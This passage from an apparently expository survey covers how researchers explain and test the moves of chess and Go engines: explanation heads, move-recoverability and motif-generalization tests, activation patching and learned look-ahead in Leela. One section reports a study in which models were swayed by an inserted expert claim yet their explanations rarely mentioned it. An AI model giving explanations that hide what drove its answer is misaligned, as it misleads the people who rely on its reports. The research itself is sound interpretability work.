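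A chess network could similarly learn to predict whether its move would change if a certain piece were removed. The correct answers would come from removing the piece and running the network again, so nobody would have to write explanations. This would combine a saliency map with an explanation head, but it would have the same problems that come from removing pieces. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must still check such descriptions with direct experiments.

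Their explanations describe the model as it was before it learned to explain. Training can change the model's answers, and its explanations may then be out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem by training with the loss

L = L_explanation + λ · L_behaviour

The second term penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers, so λ here weights behaviour, not explanation. The answers still changed somewhat. For questions with hints, when the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although all the training examples described the old behaviour. Without the second term, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

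Guo and colleagues then patched the model's activity at many places and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Patches that changed one tended to change the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the second term.

This result matters for parallel heads because the explanation does not cause the answer, yet both depend on much of the same activity. An explanation can be faithful without causing the move, just as a speedometer can be right about a car's speed without driving the wheels. A parallel head could therefore meet a standard other than Roy and colleagues' causal faithfulness. A researcher can test for this by changing the trunk's activity and checking whether the move and the reason change together. In the invented example with the two numbers, they would not, which would show that the explanation is false.

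*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that such tests need careful controls. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers with that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

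The explanations might still have depended on the expert's claim without mentioning it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the models' activity that encoded which option the expert had named, and edited the activity along it. In the strongest case, this affected the explanation more than editing along a random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiment did not establish a causal link, though it did not rule one out either.

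A chess network would need the same control. If editing the trunk's activity for "back-rank mate" changes the move, the researcher should also try an edit of the same size based on shuffled labels. Only the extra effect of the edit based on real labels would be evidence that the move depends on that reason.

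## Tests of written explanations of moves

Editing a network's activity requires access to its internals and a separate experiment for each claim. Two tests from 2026 need only the explanation, the position and other programs to do the checking. One measures whether the explanation identifies the move it explains, and the other measures whether the stated reason separates good continuations from bad ones.

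### Guessing the move from the text

Parfenova had GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from 2025, choose and explain a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles from the chess site Lichess. It did this in three styles: a brief explanation, a calculation and a lesson. A program then masked explicit mentions of the move. A second model, the decoder, received the position and the masked text and tried to infer the move. Move recoverability is the share of explanations for which the decoder's first guess is right.

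The guess can match the move that GPT-4.1-mini chose or the puzzle's solution, and these are usually different moves.

| Style | Model's own move recovered | Correct move recovered | Model had chosen the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 39.8% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Calculation | 37.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Lesson | 39.1% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

The figures for the correct move are low mostly because GPT-4.1-mini played poorly. It rarely found the solution, and only about half of its answers were legal moves, so even a text that conveyed its choice perfectly would usually lead the decoder to a wrong move.

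In this table the decoder was GPT-4.1-mini itself. With other decoders, recovery of the model's own move fell to 7 or 8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 6 to 10% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1-mini may be the best chess player of the three. It may also have chosen the same move again from the position, regardless of the text. Giving it only the position would have tested this second possibility, but Parfenova ran that control only with the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles.

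| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked text | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and a text about another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked text | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked text added one to three percentage points to the recovery rate, which could be chance. With the move names left in, both decoders recovered most of the moves, so they could do the task. Part of the gap between masked and unmasked texts comes from formatting, because an answer without a readable move counted as a failure. Llama gave a readable move in 44% of cases with masked texts and 88% with unmasked ones. Among its readable answers, recovery was 9% from the position alone, 17% with the masked text and 78% with the unmasked text.

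In a further experiment, explanations written for the wrong puzzle made Qwen2.5-32B worse at finding the correct move. The model ranked every legal move in each of the 50 puzzles by probability. Given only the position, it placed the correct move in its top three in 42% of the puzzles. Adding a brief explanation of a different puzzle lowered this to 26%, and adding one in the calculation style lowered it from 40% to 22%. Masked explanations of the right puzzle made no reliable difference. A text can therefore change a reader's choice of move even if it contains nothing true about the position.

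All of these explanations came from older and smaller models. Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN with general-purpose models, including two rated above 2000, whose texts might be much easier to decode, so Parfenova's percentages may not hold for them.

### Identifying a move without explaining it

Parfenova describes recoverability as a proxy for faithfulness, but it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose White plays the quiet pawn move h3 in the mating example, with the explanation that the king needs an escape square. This may be exactly what caused the move, but h4, g3 and g4 also give the king a safe square, so a decoder would often guess wrong. If the explanation is instead that Black's king is trapped on its back rank, a decoder would easily find the rook move, even for the invented network in which the trapped king had no effect on the choice.

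The same gap appears in natural language autoencoders, which use one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards reconstructions that closely match the original activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a close match shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activity, so the text can still be wrong about what the activity does.

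Masking is meant to keep a text from giving the move away, but it is hard to do completely. An automatic check of 60 of Parfenova's masked explanations found leftover hints, such as the word "promotion", in 57% of them. If only one pawn is close to promoting, that word is nearly enough to identify the move. Llama and Qwen recovered moves about as well under a stricter mask that removed these hints, so the hints probably had little influence on those two decoders.

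Earlier work on text classifiers had encountered both problems. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) introduced a score that accounts for whether a reader could have predicted the output from the input alone, or from an explanation that restates the output. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models used as readers often matched a classifier's output in over 70% of cases without any explanation. When they replaced the class names with neutral labels, the highest-scoring "explanation" only revealed which class each label stood for. Recoverability is therefore hard to interpret without a position-only control like Parfenova's.

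### Reasons that must hold on unseen positions

Press and Golubev test the reason against the game instead of against a reader. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gives an advantage of about one pawn and a weaker move does not. Stockfish played on from both moves to calm positions, 8 to 26 single moves later. This produced three groups of boards:

- *Positives* follow the best move and keep the advantage.
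- *Negatives* follow the weaker move.
- *Near misses* follow the best move, but the same player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

A language model sees four positives and four negatives. It writes a reason, or motif, as a short program that outputs true or false for any board. The researchers then run this program on 24 unseen boards, eight from each group. It should output true for the positives and false for the others. The motif generalization score is the lowest of the three accuracies:

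score = min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on near misses)

In one position the best move is a pawn capture on d4, and the weaker move is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true on the positives and false on the negatives, but the pawn isn't what makes the better line good. It is also on d6 in a near miss, where the advantage has gone. If the motif were true on all eight near misses, its accuracy would be 100% on the positives, 100% on the negatives and 0% on the near misses, and it would score 0.

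When Press and Golubev asked language models directly for general chess ideas, most of the motifs had this fault. One from Fable 5, which checked for White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5, scored 0. One of the exceptions, a motif from Opus 5, scored 87.5%. It was true when White had a pawn past the middle of the board and all of Black's remaining bishops and knights were on Black's own side.

### How BinProp finds reasons

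BinProp, short for "binary properties", has the language model build a collection of motifs before it explains any move. The model proposes one motif at a time, for 100 rounds. A program runs each proposal on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad, and computes

Δ = share of good positions where the motif is true − share of bad positions where it is true

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ is above one percentage point and it does not largely duplicate a better motif. The model receives the results and proposes the next motif.

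To explain a move, BinProp checks each stored motif on the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is its accuracy on the positives or its accuracy on the negatives, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ times fit and selects the top three, which a language model then puts into words.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
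| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

BinProp raised the average from 7.9% to 23.5%. Only DeepSeek's gain is small enough to be due to chance. BinProp has an advantage in this comparison because it can test candidate explanations on 200,000 positions, while direct prompting uses only eight boards.

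Even the best model scored below the average for random guessing. A program that flipped a coin for every board would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of its three group accuracies would average about 35%. Motifs can do worse than this because boards from the same game resemble each other. A poor motif tends to give the same answer on all of them, so it gets a whole group wrong and scores close to 0. A motif could therefore gain points by varying its answers erratically from board to board.

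Another experiment suggests that the generalization score does reflect chess knowledge. Press and Golubev combined sets of ten BinProp motifs into simple programs that rate positions. They tested whether each program rated the continuation of Stockfish's best move above that of a weaker move. Programs built from sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

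The method also raised all eight models' scores in Go, where the best result was 31.4%. In draughts, it raised the scores of seven models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters or International Masters, compared explanations that the same language model wrote with direct prompting and with BinProp. Each question showed two positions and one explanation from each method, without labels for the methods. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was stronger than the other.

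They picked BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5 to 70.9%) includes 50%, so the study does not firmly establish a preference. Two players who answered the same question agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where at least three quarters of the players agreed, they picked the explanation with the higher generalization score in 68.4% of cases (interval 51.4 to 84.0%). This is modest evidence that the score tracks plausibility, meaning how convincing strong players find an explanation.

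Press and Golubev state that the score does not measure whether the motifs "reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". The score also does not fully cover the text that players read, because it comes from running the program and the sentences are written afterwards. Automatic checks on those sentences cover only claims such as where the pieces stand.

### Which explanations pass

The explanation "This makes White's pieces more active" could pass Press and Golubev's test if greater activity separates the good boards from the others. It would probably fail Parfenova's, because many moves make pieces more active. An explanation could also pass Parfenova's test and fail Press and Golubev's. Suppose a player loses a winning position by pushing a pawn and explains that the pawn is now closer to promotion. A decoder could easily find the move from this explanation, but the reason would not separate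 winning boards from losing ones. The explanation might still faithfully describe why the player made the mistake.

A plan can fail the motif test and still be useful. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) judges a written plan by how well a player does with it. A language model describes how to answer the opponent's main replies, and another model or a person then plays the puzzle using this plan. The model o3 reached positions with an average winning chance of 62% without a plan and 81% with one. When Press and Golubev adapted the method for Fable 5 and converted its plans into motifs, the plans scored only 2.4% on the motif test. Converting instructions such as "if the king takes, check with the rook" into a statement about a later board removes most of their content.

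Cui and colleagues also gave 30 students puzzles with descriptions from a chess book or from o3. The students did slightly better with the book's descriptions (53% against 51%), while o3 did slightly better with its own (62% against 59%). These differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that text a language model can interpret will also help a person.

Neither of the two main tests checks every statement in a text. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) split commentary into individual claims and use a language model with chess tools to verify those that a program can check. GPT-5.4 made false claims 22.0% of the time without such tools and 9.2% of the time when it could use them while writing. A check like this would catch QUEEN's misplaced knight, which an evaluation based on playing strength, lines of play and another model's ratings can miss.

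### What an intervention would add

A sound chess reason that points to a single move could pass both main tests even if the player never used it. To find out whether the player used it, researchers have to change the reason inside the player and see whether the move changes.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this with a Leela network playing without search. In their main example, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a knight blocks Black's rook from defending the pawn. They broke the network's activity down into simpler features and found one that marks the squares the opposing rook defends. When they copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This supports the explanation that the network preferred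 the move partly because the rook did not defend h7.

Leela nevertheless gave a higher probability, 35.8%, to a pawn capture on g7. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. A faithful account of why Leela did not prefer the mate would therefore have to mention the g2 pawn. Such an account would probably fail both tests, because the pawn does not point to the capture on g7 or make that move good. This is a single position, but it shows that a faithful explanation of a move can be a poor way to teach chess.

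When a system writes its explanation before its move, researchers can edit the explanation to test whether it affects the move. *RFEval* (2026) inserts altered reasoning into a language model's output and checks whether the rest of its reasoning or its answer changes. This is close to the causal faithfulness that Roy and colleagues measured. To test QUEEN this way, researchers would have to change the reason but not the move named in the text, because QUEEN could copy a changed move. If QUEEN chose the same move after "fork" became "pin", that word probably had little effect on the choice.

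Interventions can also give misleading results. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a chess network in which a probe could accurately detect pins. Editing the network's activity along the pin direction shifted its estimates of how good its moves were, but rarely changed the move it recommended. An equally large edit along a placebo direction, which encoded only that a king and a long-range piece stood on the same line, had a larger effect. A test of a written reason therefore needs to check whether the edit changes the move, and to include an edit for a related idea that the text does not mention.

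## What stays unexplained in a player trained end to end

Lin, Jin and colleagues could trace Leela's choice through a single run of the network because it was playing without search. An engine that searches runs its network on hundreds or thousands of positions before each move, most of which never occur in the game.

### Moves that come from a search

Suppose White can capture a pawn with the queen or castle. The policy gives the capture a probability of 0.7 and castling 0.3. Black has two replies to the capture: an ordinary developing move, with probability 0.8, and a knight move that traps the queen, with probability 0.2. The program uses AlphaGo Zero's search rule with c = 1. For simplicity, every position beyond Black's reply has the same value as the one before it, and every position after castling is worth 0.1. Ten simulations then give these values for White.

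| Simulations | Line tried | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen takes pawn | +0.4 |
| 2 | Queen takes pawn, Black develops a piece | +0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | Queen takes pawn, Black's knight traps the queen | −0.8 |
| 4, 5 and 7 to 10 | White castles | +0.1 |

The capture gets four visits and an average of −0.175, and castling gets six visits and an average of 0.1, so the program castles. A saliency map of the policy in the starting position would explain the 0.7 that the policy gave the capture, a move the program rejected. An explanation head that runs once on the starting position has the same problem, unless it has learned to predict what the search will find.

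A saliency map can account for the search if a researcher removes each piece in turn and repeats the whole search, as Puri and colleagues did with Stockfish. With 1,600 simulations per search and 20 removable pieces, one map could take 33,600 runs of the network, including the search of the original position. The map would probably mark Black's knight, but it would not show that the knight matters because of its reply to a move White never played.

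Anyone who knows the rules can follow a line of play found by search, because it is a list of positions. The network's output is harder to explain because it condenses millions of training games into a few numbers. In the example, a commentator could say that White castled because the knight would have trapped the queen. But the −0.8 for the trapped queen is an output of the network, so the explanation still depends on a number that nobody has explained.

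A search also produces far more lines than anyone can read, so someone has to select a few. A developer could easily make an engine display only lines that agree with its rating, which might convince readers but teach them little about why the network rated the positions as it did. A selected line is easy to test, though. If the program in the example searches again with the knight's reply forbidden, it captures the pawn instead of castling, so that reply did cause it to castle.

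Some searches can be made easier to follow. Pálsson and two colleagues did this for Sudoku by scoring each solving technique for difficulty and steering the solver towards low-scoring steps, which people find easier to understand. For one puzzle with ten moves left, the easiest solution they found scored 33 and the hardest 342. Both fill in the same numbers, so the program can present the easier one without giving a worse answer. In chess, a program that favoured lines people can follow would sometimes choose a worse move.

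Search also overturns the network's choice in real positions. Sandmann and colleagues took the 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network finds the right move partway through its computation and then replaces it, and ran the search that Leela uses to produce its training games. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In nearly all of these puzzles, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the policy would explain a move that the full engine, given enough search, would not play.

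The network's two heads also disagreed. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy's top move. Looking one move ahead with the value head would usually have corrected the policy. The policy still matters, though, because Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine needed more search to recover the right move in these puzzles with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's.

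### Future moves inside the network

Even without search, a network's choice of move can depend on future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such a dependence in a 15-layer Leela network, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer. They asked whether the numbers for a square where a piece will land later affect the choice of the current move.

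In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. The third move of this line, counting both sides' moves, lands on h4. Activation patching tests whether the network uses information about h4 when it chooses the knight move:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
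2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and run the network on the altered position.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the numbers for h4 with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the knight move, ln(p/(1 − p)), have fallen.

Many changes to a position would affect Leela for reasons unrelated to look-ahead, so the researchers generated random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected a weaker network. They also used only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

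At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The altered square had the most influence in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move had the most in the last layers.

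The researchers also found that an attention head in layer 12, a component that passes information between squares, often links the future move to the current one by carrying information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The strength of this link is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

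A saliency map of the puzzle would not show any of this. The square h4 is empty at the start, so a method that removes pieces gives it no score. The map would probably mark the rook on d4, because there is no mate without it, but it would also mark the rook if it only defended something from d4. Placing a piece on h4 would test whether the square has to stay free, but would not show that the network represents a rook arriving there. The network computes the relevant information about h4, so it is not in the input that the map scores.

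An explanation head could give a better explanation by outputting the expected line of play, but researchers would still need a test such as patching to show that the move depended on that line.

Jenner and colleagues studied one line per puzzle and followed it only to the third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The network's activity showed only a weak trace of the seventh move, which seems to be close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The effects also varied with the type of puzzle. For example, patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when Black's reply captured on the square White had just moved to, but very little effect in some other patterns. One attention head mattered more when the line ended in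 checkmate, and another mattered more when it did not.

Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two lines that the network rated about equally good. Disrupting the landing square of the first move in one line made the network more likely to start the other. Disrupting the third move's square often had the same effect. This suggests that the network compares lines to some extent rather than only following one. Cruz says that the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

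A correct description of this look-ahead can still fail to explain the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching and probing experiments on the puzzles in which Leela's network replaces the right move, and found the same signs of look-ahead. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%. Setting the connection between the third and first moves to zero reduced this to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was supporting the right move, but other parts of the network outweighed it. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention layer, and only the final processing step replaced it.

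Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, but they don't know how the network implements that preference. No one has precisely described the look-ahead itself, either. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical positions, so it is unclear how much the look-ahead contributes to a quiet move in an ordinary game.

### Knowledge without a name

Unlike future moves, some of what a network learned from playing itself may have no name. A researcher cannot label training examples for an explanation head with a concept that nobody has identified.

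*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well human concepts match the internal activity of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The concepts included centre control and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot drive a knight away. The early layers encoded these concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers, which are responsible for the network's stronger play, reached only 50 to 65%.

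The low accuracy in the deeper layers fits the idea that the network moves from human concepts to its own. But it may also mean that these layers encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, as happened with the queen in Pálsson and Björnsson's compression network. Deeper layers also don't always show this pattern. Tomlin and colleagues found that many Go terms were easiest to predict from the later layers.

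*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a way to find concepts without starting from human words. It represents a concept as a vector, a list of weights on the units in one of AlphaZero's layers. The method can compare the line that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, then use convex optimisation to look for a vector that gives the selected line higher scores than the rejected ones while using few units.

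Suppose a layer has three units. Their activity is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in the preferred line and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the lines 0.9 and 0.1, so the first unit alone separates them. If the same vector also separates preferred from rejected lines in other positions, it may represent a general feature of the lines AlphaZero prefers.

Many such vectors would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another network could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions. It was novel if it contained information missing from human games.

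Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved positions in which a concept was strongly present, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, and finally solved new ones. All four improved, although they were given moves and lines of play to study and no written definition of the concept.

So people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero learned without a list of labels. However, the study had only four participants, and part of their improvement could have come from practice. The grandmasters also may have found AlphaZero's moves more often through their own explanations, in ordinary chess terms, rather than on the basis AlphaZero used.

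The researchers tested grandmasters only on concepts that a student network had learned, so the result gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. A concept vector that no student network learned might be meaningless, or it might represent something that works only in combination with the rest of AlphaZero.

### Players with built-in structure

Older engines avoid part of this problem because people wrote the rules they use to rate positions. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation added up terms such as material, mobility and king safety. If these were +1.0, +0.3 and −0.5, the rating was +0.8, and the list of terms explained it completely. But Stockfish still chose its moves by searching through millions of positions, so it could play moves that nobody could easily explain.

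Stockfish's neural network has no such list. To compare it with the hand-written terms, Pálsson and Björnsson used surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. The weights of a linear surrogate, for example, estimate how much each piece contributes to the network's ratings. If a surrogate built from the hand-written terms predicts +0.8 and the network outputs +1.5, the missing 0.7 comes from something the terms don't capture the way the surrogate combines them. It could be a new concept, or a familiar one that depends on other features of the position in a complicated way.

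Pálsson and Björnsson found differences between the network and the hand-written evaluation, which Stockfish's developers later removed from the engine. That evaluation was calculated directly from a list of terms. The terms are still useful for describing the network, but such a description only approximates what the network computes.

A program can also have structure without hand-written knowledge. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had a policy network to propose moves and a value network to rate positions, and AlphaGo Zero merged them. Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo’s Children Explainable*, considers whether the merger made the program harder to explain. Park compares the policy network to abduction, coming up with hypotheses, and the value network to inference to the best explanation, judging which of them is best. As long as separate networks did these jobs, people could in principle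 follow how AlphaGo arrived at a move, but a single network seems to remove that possibility.

One of Park's examples comes from AlphaGo's match against the professional Fan Hui. The policy network gave 60% to a natural-looking move at the bottom of the board and 35% to an invasion in the corner. The value network gave the invasion its highest rating, 54%, and rated the natural-looking move very low. Anyone comparing the two networks' outputs could see that AlphaGo proposed the natural-looking move but then judged it to be poor.

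Park presents the case against the merger as a thought experiment, then rejects most of it. A merged network can still propose and judge moves, so removing the separate policy network doesn't remove its function. But Park sees "a grain of truth" in the objection, because the merged network predicted professional moves slightly less accurately, and suggests that researchers who want explainable players should consider separate networks again.

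The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for this. Accuracy measures how often the network's moves match those of professional players, and a network could match them more often without being easier to understand. The comparison in the Fan Hui game is also still possible with AlphaGo Zero, which has both a policy head and a value head. Sandmann and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they found that Leela's value head conflicted with its policy.

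The merger did remove the certainty that the two outputs come from separate computations. A researcher who changes a separate value network knows that the policy will stay the same, while a change to a shared trunk can affect both outputs. But each of AlphaGo's two networks was itself trained as a whole, and separating them doesn't explain why the policy network gave the invasion 35%. A reason found in one separate network is also less likely to apply to the other, whereas heads on a shared trunk have at least some activity in common.

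### How much would count as an explanation

*Challenge* (DanielFilan, 2021), a post on an AI safety forum, sets the much more demanding goal of knowing everything that the best available Go program knows about Go. The goal is so demanding because people are trying to build far more capable networks without understanding the computation inside current ones. Go is a convenient place to start because people already have some theory of the game, and because understanding a Go program requires understanding how it plans as well as which visual patterns it detects.

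Someone who met the challenge could write a new program that played like the original without copying its weights. They could also predict, without running the original, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves. A saliency map or an explanation of a single move helps little with either task. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* later described strategies that beat KataGo despite its strength, which shows how much people had failed to predict about its play.

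Many commenters on *Challenge* thought it was impossible. One, interstice, argued that part of a program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features that happens to predict who will win. The weights might have no simpler description, so there would be nothing to understand beyond the numbers. Chess endgame tables are an even clearer case. They list the perfect result for every position with a few pieces, and a person can understand how a computer builds them without being able to play those positions perfectly.

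Others objected to the word "know". If the program's knowledge consists only of the weights that make it play well, having the same knowledge would require being a copy of the program. DanielFilan replied that the challenge was about knowledge that can be stated as propositions, and that finding a satisfactory definition was part of the task. Another suggestion was to measure how accurately people predict the program's moves. That test would need rules against running the program or anything equivalent. It would also be harder than becoming an equally strong player, because the person would have to choose the same moves as the program rather than equally good ones.

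The commenter Nisan proposed an easier version: a system that could correctly explain any game, move or principle as the program understands it, so that nobody would have to hold all of its knowledge at once. Nisan also asked whether the knowledge could fit into a one-year course for professional players. An explanation head or a system like QUEEN looks like a small step towards such a system, but the explanations would have to describe what the player itself uses, and QUEEN explains its own moves instead of Leela's. S I and colleagues' results also suggest that a written summary of an engine's analysis loses some of the engine's knowledge.

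Requiring a reason for every move could also cause problems. Professional Go players would probably play worse if they could choose only moves they could fully justify, because much of their skill lies in judgements they cannot put into words. They might also make up reasons after choosing a move, and refuting such a reason would not change their opinion of the move. An explanation head can similarly output a wrong reason for a good move.

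An incomplete explanation can still be useful for a limited purpose. The four grandmasters improved without understanding all of AlphaZero. Greydanus and colleagues' maps of Ms. Pac-Man left most of the network unexplained but helped the researchers discover that the rewards lacked a penalty.

Sandmann and colleagues used a partial explanation to improve Leela's play. When they changed its activity at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 92.4% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%. With the best setting, it solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. The explanation helped them find a fault and correct much of it, but it wasn't enough to predict which positions actually called for caution.
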